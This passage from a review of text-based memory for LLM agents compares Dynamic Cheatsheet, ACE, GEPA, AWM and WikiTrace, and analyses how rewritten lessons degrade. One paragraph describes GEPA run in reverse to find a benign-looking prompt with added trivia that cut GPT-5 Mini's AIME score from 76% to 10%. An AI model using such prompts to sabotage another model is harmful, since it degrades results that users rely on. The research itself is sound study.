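| Whole store shown at every step | 163 |
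| Advice from Opus 4.6, no store | 169 |
| Store with selective reminders | 170 |
| Store with a reminder at every step | 171 |

Advice from the stronger model accounts for 16 of Sonnet's 17 extra successes, and adding the store accounts for one. The store's effect varied widely by type of task, though. Compared with advice alone, the store raised success on airline tasks from 62% to 78% but lowered it on telephone tasks from 66.7% to 57.9%.

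The store also covers only the current task. The experiment shows that a well-timed note can change an agent's next action, but not that a lesson from one task will guide the agent in another.

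## Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE: one document updated after every task

In the Game of 24, a lesson from one task clearly carries over to the next. The player must combine four given numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24. Given 7, 7, 8 and 11, for example, the player can write 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave 100 such puzzles to GPT-4o, which solved 10 of them. When the model could carry a sheet of notes from one puzzle to the next, it solved 99.

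Unlike ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet has no practice phase. It keeps a single document, the sheet, which a model rewrites with every new question. ACE, its successor from October 2025, also keeps a single document, but the model only adds to it.

### The generator and the curator

Dynamic Cheatsheet uses one model in two roles. The generator answers question $x_i$ with the current sheet $M_i$ in its prompt. The curator then reads the sheet, the question and the answer $\tilde{y}_i$, and writes the next sheet:

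$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The curator has to judge whether a solution is worth keeping without access to the correct answer. This is easy in the Game of 24, where simple arithmetic shows whether an expression makes 24, but much harder for a graduate-level physics question.

A second version adds retrieval. It finds the three earlier questions most similar to the new one and shows them to the curator, along with the model's answers. In this version, the curator updates the sheet before the generator answers, so it can adapt the sheet to the new question.

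The published paper, *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2026), prints the curator's instructions for the retrieval version. The sheet can be about 2,000 to 2,500 words long. Each entry has a description, an example, the numbers of the questions it came from, and a count of how often the strategy has helped solve a problem. The instructions include a warning that anything the curator doesn't copy into the new sheet will be lost.

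### One program for a hundred puzzles

After 100 puzzles, GPT-4o's sheet contained an entry called "Game 24 Solver Strategy". It states the rules, works through one example (6, 8, 8 and 12 make 24 as 6 × (8 + 8 − 12)), gives a few tips, and ends with a Python program that searches for a solution by brute force.

Such a program has at most 7,680 expressions to check, because four numbers have at most 24 orders, the three operations between them allow 64 combinations, and there are five ways to place the brackets. A computer can check them all almost instantly. A language model doing the arithmetic in prose tries only a few and makes mistakes.

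Suzgun and colleagues ran three controls that help measure the sheet's contribution. The first is a plain prompt. The second uses the full instructions, which encourage the model to write and run Python, but leaves the sheet empty. The third has no curator and pastes in the three most similar earlier questions with the model's answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Empty sheet | Raw examples | Sheet | Sheet with retrieval |
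|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation balancing, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Equation balancing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| AIME 2020–24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
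| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

In the Game of 24, 9 of the 89 points that GPT-4o gained came from the instructions, and the other 80 came from turning experience into a lesson on the sheet. Raw examples did not help, presumably because most of the retrieved answers were wrong.

Almost all of the sheet's contribution comes from this entry, and probably from its last part. Suzgun and colleagues report that GPT-4o came to rely almost completely on Python scripts, which make tips such as "test all permutations" redundant. A reader can see exactly what the agent learned and run the program to check it. After the first few puzzles, successive versions of the sheet shared most of their wording.

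The sheet can preserve a good method only if the model finds one first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same curator instructions and puzzles, but it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. It never stored a general method, and its score hardly changed.

### Smaller gains on other tasks

The other results in the table depend less on the sheet. In equation balancing, the model fills in missing operators, as in 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. GPT-4o gained 38 of its 50 points from the instructions alone and reached 100% with raw examples. Claude was the only model that needed the sheet to reach 100%.

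Claude's score on 133 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 6.7% to 40.6%. The instructions accounted for 23.4 points of that 33.9-point gain, raw examples for another 9, and the curated sheet for only 1.5, or two questions.

The sheet did better on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Claude answered 15 correctly with the sheet, 11 with an empty sheet and 13 with raw examples. Suzgun and colleagues also tested a majority vote among three answers, which got 10 right. Three answers with an empty sheet take about 1,480 tokens and one answer with the sheet takes about 1,830, so the vote is a reasonable control for the amount of computation. Still, a lead of five questions in 30 over the vote is small, and the researchers couldn't afford enough repeated runs to report margins of error.

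On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude scored 5 points higher with the sheet and retrieval than with raw examples alone. GPT-4o scored 2 points higher, which only matched its score with a plain prompt. On a set of engineering questions, GPT-4o scored 51.6% with an empty sheet and 44.0% with a full one. One program can solve every Game of 24 puzzle, but no single entry in the sheet can answer questions that each require a different piece of knowledge.

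Weaker models gained less. GPT-4o-mini scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 with an empty sheet and 13.3% with either version of the full sheet. It produced too few correct solutions to fill the sheet with good advice, and it was poor at refining what it had stored. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved on some tasks, rising from 41.9% to 49.0% on GPQA-Diamond with retrieval. The reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o1 showed little or no consistent gain, which the researchers attribute partly to long-winded solutions.

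Claude's sheet for AIME 2024 is also much less informative than GPT-4o's for the Game of 24. Its first entry, a "Systematic Problem Analysis Framework", has 11 steps, such as stating the requirements clearly and breaking the problem into manageable parts. After 20 questions, the entry's count was 20. Claude got only 15 of the 30 questions right in the reported results, so if the count comes from the same run, it can't be a count of successes. The curator seems to have added one after every question, whether or not the answer was correct.

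### Context collapse

An entry in the sheet survives only if the curator copies it into the next version. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote a remark that the previous content had been preserved instead of copying it. At the next update, the curator had only that remark to work from.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, recorded a more severe loss, which they call context collapse. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps in which an agent writes Python code to send payments, sort files or manage playlists. After 60 updates, the sheet was 18,282 tokens long and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the sheet in 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any sheet.

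That single rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. It erased the 3 points the agent had gained from the sheet and left it nearly 7 points worse off than with no sheet at all. It is unclear why a very short sheet would be worse than none. Perhaps the agent wasted effort looking for guidance in it, since it was still prompted to search the sheet for strategies.

The length limit may have contributed. A sheet of 18,282 tokens is roughly 14,000 words, more than five times the limit in the published instructions for the retrieval version. If the version in this test had the same limit, that could explain why the curator shortened the sheet, but not why it cut it to 122 tokens.

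This one case doesn't show how often sheets collapse. In the paper's main comparison, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 65.5% on AppWorld's normal tasks, slightly above the agent without a sheet. But the risk comes with the design, because any update can erase everything the agent has learned. The agent gets no warning, and a person who reads only the new sheet would see a few tidy sentences with no sign of what was lost.

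### ACE: add entries, don't rewrite

Zhang and colleagues designed ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, to prevent such a loss. ACE stores its lessons in a "playbook" of separate bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, its text, and separate counts of how often the model has marked it helpful and harmful.

ACE uses the same model in three roles. The generator attempts the task and points out which bullets were useful or misleading. The reflector studies the attempt, identifies the cause of any error, and labels the bullets helpful, harmful or neutral. The curator compares the reflector's insights with the playbook and proposes new bullets for anything missing.

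*DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE, writes the update as

$$\mathcal{P}_{t+1} = \text{Apply}(\mathcal{P}_t, \Delta_t)$$

where $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the playbook after $t$ tasks and $\Delta_t$ is the set of edits. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model writes the whole of $M_{i+1}$. In ACE, the model writes only $\Delta_t$, and an ordinary program inserts the edits, so the old bullets don't pass through the model at all.

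An example in the reflector's prompt shows the steps. An agent has to add up payments involving its user's roommates. It guesses who the roommates are by searching payment descriptions for words such as "rent", and gets a total of 79 instead of 1,068. The reflector traces the error to the wrong source, because the phone's contact list records who is a roommate. The curator then adds a bullet saying to always identify people from the correct app.

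ACE compares the embeddings of bullets and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window. This step doesn't remove bad advice, and the only operation in the curator's printed prompts is to add a bullet, so a bullet with a high harmful count can stay in the playbook indefinitely.

### Results with and without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld and two financial tasks. In FiNER, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 types. In Formula, it extracts figures from filings and calculates with them. In the "offline" tests, the agent built its playbook from training tasks, in up to five passes, and then used it on new tasks. In the "online" tests, it updated the playbook as it worked through the test tasks. The AppWorld figures are averages of four scores from normal and harder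 tasks.

| Method | Sees correct answers while learning | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Worked examples in the prompt, offline | yes | 46.0 | 72.3 | 67.0 |
| ACE, offline | yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline | no | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | yes | not tested | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | no | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
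| ACE, online | yes | not tested | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, online | no | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, the agent performed only slightly worse when it learned without correct answers, because running its code gave it a good deal of feedback. The reflector's prompt also has a field for the results of AppWorld's unit tests. If the version without correct answers still received those results, it had much more than error messages to learn from.

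FiNER gives no such feedback, because a wrong label looks like a right one. Without the correct answers, ACE gained 0.4 points offline and lost 3.4 online. Dynamic Cheatsheet lost points on both financial tasks under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the playbook. Reflexion's agents had the same weakness when they had no reliable signal that they had failed.

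Worked examples raised the AppWorld score by 3.6 points, compared with 17.0 for ACE, so most of ACE's gain depends on something more than seeing solved tasks. This comparison comes close to controlling for raw experience, although the examples came from the training set rather than the agent's own attempts.

### What each part of ACE adds

An ablation on AppWorld removed parts of the offline system:

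| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4 |
| One pass, no reflector | 55.1 |
| One pass with the reflector | 56.8 |
| Up to five passes with the reflector | 59.4 |

Without the reflector or repeated passes, ACE still gains 12.7 of the 17.0 points. The reflector adds 1.7 and the repeated passes add 2.6. The researchers didn't test ACE with full rewrites in place of additions, so the evidence for additions comes from the collapse they observed and the comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

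ACE's online score of 59.5, which is 7.6 points above Dynamic Cheatsheet's, comes from an agent that had already built a playbook on the training tasks. Starting from an empty playbook, ACE scored 56.1, which reduces its lead to 4.2 points. That is the fairer comparison if Dynamic Cheatsheet also started with nothing.

Some of the knowledge may also have come from the researchers. One bullet in the finished AppWorld playbook advises the agent to "always resolve identities from the correct source app", which repeats the wording of the roommate example in the curator's prompt. The agent may have copied this rule instead of learning it from experience. Agents can learn such a rule without the example, since GEPA, which doesn't include it, produced a similar one about finding roommates in the phone's contacts. But no ablation removes the examples from ACE's prompts, so we don't know how much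 of the gain came from them.

Additions have a clearer advantage in speed and cost. On FiNER, Dynamic Cheatsheet took about 65,100 seconds and $17.70 to process the test online, because the model had to write out the whole sheet after every question. ACE took about 5,500 seconds and $2.90.

### GEPA: evolving a prompt through written reflection

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to learning in text by keeping a pool of competing prompts. In each round, it picks one and runs it on three training tasks. A model reads the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three tasks, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best overall validation score.

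GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, except those that another prompt dominates. When it chooses which prompt to develop next, it favours those that lead on more tasks. Always picking the best prompt would make it keep refining a single idea. Across four sets of tasks, GEPA's selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

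In one test, GEPA started with a one-line prompt for writing the second search query for a HotpotQA question and evolved it into one that fills most of a page. The new prompt's main lesson is to search for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the next query should name the region. A person could use this advice in their own searches.

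Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They used Qwen3 8B and gave GRPO 24,000 attempts for each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Before learning | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
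| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better on five of the six sets, with far fewer attempts. It used most of those attempts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 for training to reach its best prompts. A page of readable text can therefore hold more useful learning than thousands of weight updates, at least for a small model on tasks like these.

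The result doesn't show that updating text is generally better than updating weights. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback named the documents the system had failed to find, while GRPO learned only from a score. GRPO also barely improved on HotpotQA and got worse on IFBench, so a better-tuned version might have done more. GRPO's clear win was on AIME, where the model probably needed greater skill at mathematics, which instructions can only partly supply.

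GEPA's lessons also carry over between models. Prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B and used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini raised its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of what GEPA learned was therefore about the tasks rather than one model's behavior.

### A short prompt or a long playbook?

Zhang and colleagues criticise GEPA for "brevity bias", their term for a tendency to favour short, general instructions over useful detail. In their offline tests, GEPA scored 46.4 on AppWorld, 73.5 on FiNER and 71.5 on Formula, well behind ACE on all three.

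But the AppWorld prompt that GEPA produced has plenty of detail, and some of its six strategies for particular kinds of task are far too specific. The strategy for organising files by date is to move files from March to a folder called Rome, files from April to Santorini, and the rest to Berlin. Another is to label payment requests "I paid for cable bill." These are details of individual training tasks that the model wrote down as general rules. Anyone who read the prompt would notice the mistake at once and could delete the lines.

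ACE's printed prompt also includes three worked examples, while GEPA's has none, which may explain part of the gap. ACE also needed fewer attempts on AppWorld, 357 compared with GEPA's 1,434. But GEPA tests each new prompt before keeping it, while ACE adds its bullets without testing them.

How long the document should be depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that HotpotQA may need only short instructions and the Game of 24 only a single rule. A long playbook helps more when success depends on many small facts, such as how each app in AppWorld formats its data.

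### Reading a playbook

ACE's AppWorld playbook has sections for strategies, code and troubleshooting. The bullet `ts-00003` covers failed logins and suggests, among other things, using the phone number as the username instead of the email address. A newcomer to AppWorld would want to know details like this, and a summary would probably drop them.

A careful reader can also find faults in the bullets. For example, `code-00013` contains a short piece of Python that groups artists by song title, so it merges the artists of different songs that share a title. A programmer could correct that bullet without touching the rest, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts could remove outdated or private information the same way.

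The main obstacle to reading these documents is their length. The curator's prompt contains a reference to a bullet numbered 263, so the designers evidently expected playbooks with hundreds of entries. A sheet at Dynamic Cheatsheet's limit of 2,500 words takes about ten minutes to read, and one of 18,282 tokens, the size at which the AppWorld sheet collapsed, takes about an hour. Zhang and colleagues chose length deliberately, arguing that people often benefit from concise generalisations, while language models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out what is relevant.

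A reader with little time might start with the bullets that have the highest helpful counts. *AgentStream* (2026), a later test of several learning agents, includes the counts in its ACE prompt and instructs the acting agent to prefer bullets with many helpful marks and few harmful ones, and to name any bullet that influences a decision. These references make it much easier to trace an action back to a lesson than in ExpeL, where the agent doesn't name any rules.

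The references and counts are still a model's opinions. In AgentStream's version, the reflector judges each attempt from the reasoning alone, so it may credit a bullet that led to a wrong answer. An old bullet has also had more chances to be marked than a new one. Reading the document doesn't show whether a bullet matters. Testing that would require removing the bullet and running the agent again.

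Reading may not even reveal which lines do harm. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME questions. The resulting prompt was a correct set of instructions with a few sentences of trivia added, including that honey never spoils. The score fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model gave the placeholder from the formatting instructions as its final answer. A person reading the prompt might find the trivia odd but would be unlikely to expect that effect.

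*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) instead uses randomised experiments to find out which blocks of an ACE playbook help. After long growth, some playbooks had become worse than having none. At that stage, the method selected a smaller set of blocks in six of nine settings. These sets had at most 44% of the average playbook's tokens, which leaves a person less to read, and they scored 4.7 points higher on average than the best choice among whole playbooks or no playbook.

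## What repeated rewriting does to lessons

Context collapse can ruin a store of lessons in a single update. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from ACE's designers, studied slower damage that builds up as a model repeatedly revises its lessons. They started from useful experience, either problems the agent had already solved or correct solutions the researchers supplied, so if the lessons still got worse, the revising was probably the cause.

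### The same trajectories, presented three ways

Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld to compare three ways a model can write lessons from trajectories. The model can write them from all the trajectories in one update, or write a separate list for each type of task and join the lists. It can also take the trajectories in small batches and revise its existing lessons after each one, as an agent does when it learns while it works. At test time the agent saw every lesson, so poor retrieval could not affect the results.

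Separate lists worked better than one update for everything. Streaming the trajectories in batches scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than writing lessons from the whole pool. Batches that mixed task types did more harm than batches of one type. In neural network training, by contrast, mixing old and new tasks usually reduces forgetting.

In a longer run, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful ALFWorld trajectories, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then revised them 200 times, reading six trajectories each time. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final revision, and 19 without lessons. Some of this loss may come from the weaker editor rather than the repeated editing. In a similar run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one in a single update, and the number of tasks Qwen completed fell from 37 to 24.

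Lessons also became less useful on WebShop with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM). Its lessons are routines called workflows, which combine a short explanation with a sequence of actions and leave blanks for details such as a product's colour or size. The agent scored 0.64 with workflows from 8 trajectories but only 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same as with no workflows. Agents that read the trajectories directly did not decline in this way.

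### Puzzles with known answers

To see what goes wrong inside the store, Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a series of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows several pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the agent must write a Python program that makes the same change. Each puzzle's rule combines one of six ways to select shapes, such as the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven ways to change them, such as recolouring. Because the researchers know the rule behind each puzzle, they can tell when a lesson mixes up two rules.

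The agent has one store for puzzles with their solutions and another for lessons. At each step it can retain a solved puzzle, delete an entry, or consolidate some puzzles into a lesson. In one setting it must consolidate at every step and cannot keep the puzzles. In another it chooses freely, and in a third it can only retain and delete.

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles without any memory. It then went through them ten times, revising its lessons after each puzzle with the correct solution in view. With the resulting lessons, it solved only 10 of the 19 (53%). The paper's abstract reports a 54% failure rate for GPT-5.4, but 9 failures out of 19 is 47%. When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it solved 18.

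Ten repeats of this experiment gave 55.8% for the streamed lessons and 70.0% for lessons from a single update. The gap between the two methods is therefore real, but the single update was more harmful than it first looked. The 100% starting point is also too high, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it would probably have missed some on a second attempt without memory.

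A larger test used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its attempts without memory.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The choice of puzzles favours the first row, but it can't explain the drop of almost 17 points between the first round and the tenth. The average also doesn't show that, after one round, the lessons had made the agent more reliable on some puzzles but unable to solve others. It never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time.

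### Stronger models and other designs

Zhang and colleagues then gave four newer models full control of their own notes, which they could inspect, revise or delete. Each ran in the coding agent OpenCode, with as much reasoning as the model allowed. The table shows accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step of the peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
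| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle better than its result without memory. Because each peak is the best of several noisy measurements, some of the later decline would happen by chance. But GLM and DeepSeek each fell by 11 puzzles out of 50, which is too much for chance to be the main reason.

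The researchers also tested seven memory systems with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5, and each system fell from its peak in at least one setting. ACE adds bullets instead of rewriting them, but it still lost 50 points by step 400 with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld. With Sonnet 5, it lost 10 points on the same tasks. On WebShop, losses with Sonnet 5 ranged from 0 to 7.6 points, depending on the system.

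A longer prompt does not explain these results. When the researchers added 3,200 irrelevant puzzles (about 790,000 tokens) to the prompt, accuracy fell by less than 4 points. They also used GEPA to find a better prompt for an agent with damaged lessons. The new prompt instructed the agent to treat any strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule," and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%.

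### Lessons compared with the runs behind them

If rewriting loses information, an agent might do better with the runs than with the lessons. Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing agents a separate summary of each past run. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed with all the summaries in the prompt.

| Tasks and model | No memory | Run summaries | ACE with correct answers | ACE without | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
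|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 57 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

On ALFWorld, the summaries beat every lesson system with all three models. In four repeats with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent scored 91.1% with summaries, 75.3% with ACE and 51.6% without memory. Turning the experience into shared lessons therefore lost about 16 of the 40 points that the experience had added.

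The AppWorld results are less clear. With Qwen3.5-27B, ACE with correct answers beat the summaries 76% to 73%, but the test had only 100 tasks, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE without correct answers beat the summaries 74% to 66%. This result is also odd, because ACE did 14 points worse with the correct answers than without them.

For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 condensed each run into a summary with a description, a shortened trajectory and some strategic guidelines, so the summaries probably contained lessons of their own. The comparison is therefore a better test of merging lessons across runs than of writing lessons at all.

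### How a lesson goes wrong

Some lessons go wrong because the model groups experiences that don't belong together. One entry was supposed to describe puzzles in which the agent keeps only the shapes inside a frame. Its later steps are to find a matching shape outside the frame and then "mark the center cell of the interior object's bounding box" in the outside shape's colour. The matching step comes from a second type of puzzle and the marking step from a third, and no puzzle in the set followed the combined rule.

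Grouping can also fail because lessons from one type of puzzle displace the others in the store. After ten passes through 19 puzzles of six types, GPT-5.4 had a single lesson left, which was to find a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. That lesson is correct for some puzzles, but the agent also looked for a frame in a new puzzle where the rule was to delete every shape of one colour. It produced an empty grid and failed all ten examples. Without memory, the same model solved the puzzle with an eight-line program.

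A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In the 200-revision ALFWorld run, an early lesson correctly linked the desk lamp to tasks that involve examining something in the light. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons contained some version of "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching," though only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed the lamp. The lessons had also lost a useful tip that the agent can cool an object at the fridge or clean it at the sink without putting it inside first.

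An ExpeL run lost conditions in the same way. Its highest-voted rule started as advice for examining one object with another and had a counter of 28. After 200 updates, the counter was at 99 and the rule opened with a platitude, "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal." Edits had replaced the rule's main idea at least twice, but the counter still included votes for the earlier versions.

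Lessons from different tasks can interfere with one another as they lose the conditions under which they apply. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini through 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple experiments. The model finished 203 points lower when it used a combined store of lessons from all tasks so far than when it rebuilt the store for each task. Overgeneral lessons also built up about five times as fast in the combined store, according to ratings by a model acting as judge.

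The third fault is overfitting, in which a lesson follows the examples too closely. When the researchers repeatedly gave the agent one type of puzzle, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. But the clearest overspecific entries in the appendix come from other runs. In one bullet about heating a mug, ACE wrote that the last action is usually "a direct 'put/place mug in cabinet' step", although other tasks of this type end at a countertop or a shelf. ACE wrote this while working through all six types of ALFWorld task, so a narrow range of tasks is not the only cause of overfitting.

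Repeated rewriting can also make a lesson too vague. GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes 50 times from a single puzzle, in which the agent had to recolour the largest shape. It mentioned size in the first version, but in the last it wrote "Find the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute" without specifying which attribute.

### When a good-looking lesson is wrong

A reader would probably catch the vague rule, but other entries are specific and sensible and still harmful. One AWM workflow for WebShop, "Search across pages when the first results do not match", is to keep turning pages until a suitable product appears, but it includes no definition of "suitable" and no rule for when to give up.

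Zhang and colleagues deleted this workflow and left the other seven unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and GPT-5-mini's from 18 to 23. Both models turned pages less than half as often, and GPT-5.4-mini's page turns fell from 421 to 181. They ran each version only once, but the change in behaviour is large and matches the workflow's advice. Unlike many of the lessons that Zhao and colleagues damaged, this one clearly changed what the agent did.

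A lesson can even describe a rule that doesn't exist. In one run, GPT-5.4 updated the store using its failed programs as well as its successful ones, and it mistook a recurring bug, which erased the leftmost cell of a row, for a deliberate technique. The resulting lesson describes "glyph-like objects" with strokes that the agent must shift, and it gives detailed steps for redrawing them. The puzzles contain nothing like this, but someone who hadn't seen them would have no reason to doubt the lesson.

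More detail in a lesson also doesn't mean that the store has improved. After one round on ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini's advice on testing whether a substance conducts electricity was to "build the circuit, observe the switch result" and pick the matching box. After 20 rounds, the advice was to "assemble a clean circuit with battery, wires, switch, and bulb". The later wording is, if anything, more helpful, but the average score with the whole store had fallen from 7.45 to −8.66.

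Lee and colleagues found a similar error by checking a lesson against a run it came from. According to an ExpeL rule for ALFWorld's lamp tasks, a task ends when the lamp is on and the object is beside it, "either on the surface or in your hand". An agent that had to look at a vase followed the rule, switched on the lamp beside the vase and declared the task done, but the attempt failed. In one of the runs behind the rule, the lamp was on from the fourth turn with a pencil next to it, but the game continued until the agent picked up the pencil at the eighth.

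### Rewriting less, and less often

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the process causes the damage by varying what GPT-5.4 could do to its lessons on ARC-AGI Stream. In every version of the test, the model had to write lessons after each puzzle.

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add, with old lessons visible | 50.0% |
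| Add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Only add, with old lessons hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, the agent scored 38.6%. Forbidding rewrites but allowing deletion gained about 21 points. Hiding the old lessons from a model that could only add new ones gained 20, presumably because mistakes in the old lessons no longer shaped the new ones. Rewriting lessons and carrying over old mistakes therefore seem about equally harmful, although the researchers call rewriting the worst single step. Even the best lesson-writing version scored lower than using the solved puzzles, so a model loses some information the first time it writes a lesson.

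Hiding old lessons from the model isn't a practical remedy, because the model repeats lessons it can't see. With batches of eight puzzles, the store grew to almost five times as many entries and no longer fitted in the context window.

Accuracy was higher when the model consolidated lessons less often. At step 400, it averaged 43.2% when the model had to write lessons after every puzzle, 47.8% with batches of 8, and 59.0% with batches of 32. A larger batch lets the model compare more examples before it decides which ones belong together. Some deployed agents apply a similar idea when they review their notes between sessions.

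Another option is to let the agent decide when to consolidate. Agents with this choice mostly stored solved puzzles and wrote few lessons. Nearly all the benefit came from the solved puzzles, and agents given only the lessons did no better than agents without memory. According to the abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate. The averages over ten runs are less favourable. At step 400, agents with this choice led by 6 points when updates followed every puzzle, but trailed by 8 points with batches of 8 and by 4 with batches of 32. Keeping the solved puzzles seems to matter more than who decides when to summarise them.

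### Linking a lesson to its evidence

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues presented WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the run it came from. A model reads one run at a time and writes up to three lessons from it, each with a note on when it applies. WikiTrace never merges, edits or deletes a lesson.

The agent sees all the lessons at the start of a task. It is instructed to open a lesson's source run if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and to do so again whenever an action fails. In a Minecraft crafting task, for example, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links to the source runs followed the wrong lesson and failed.

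WikiTrace's lessons alone raised the average score by 7.5 points over an agent without memory, and its links added another 3.2. AWM, ExpeL and ReasoningBank raised it by only 0.8 to 2.2 points. Lessons that a model writes once and does not revise can therefore be very useful, though these systems also differ in other ways. For instance, ExpeL learned only from successful runs in this comparison.

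Because gains and losses can cancel out in an average, Lee and colleagues also measured them separately. If $B$ is the usual result without memory and $M$ is the result with it, where 1 means success and 0 means failure, then

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M=1 \mid B=0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M=0 \mid B=1)$$

Rerunning the agent without memory gave a Regression of 9.7%, because its output varies. Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links added. The researchers also collected 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A model compared the runs and attributed 184 of these failures to the agent following something in the store. The most common fault was an incorrect lesson, which accounted for 70.

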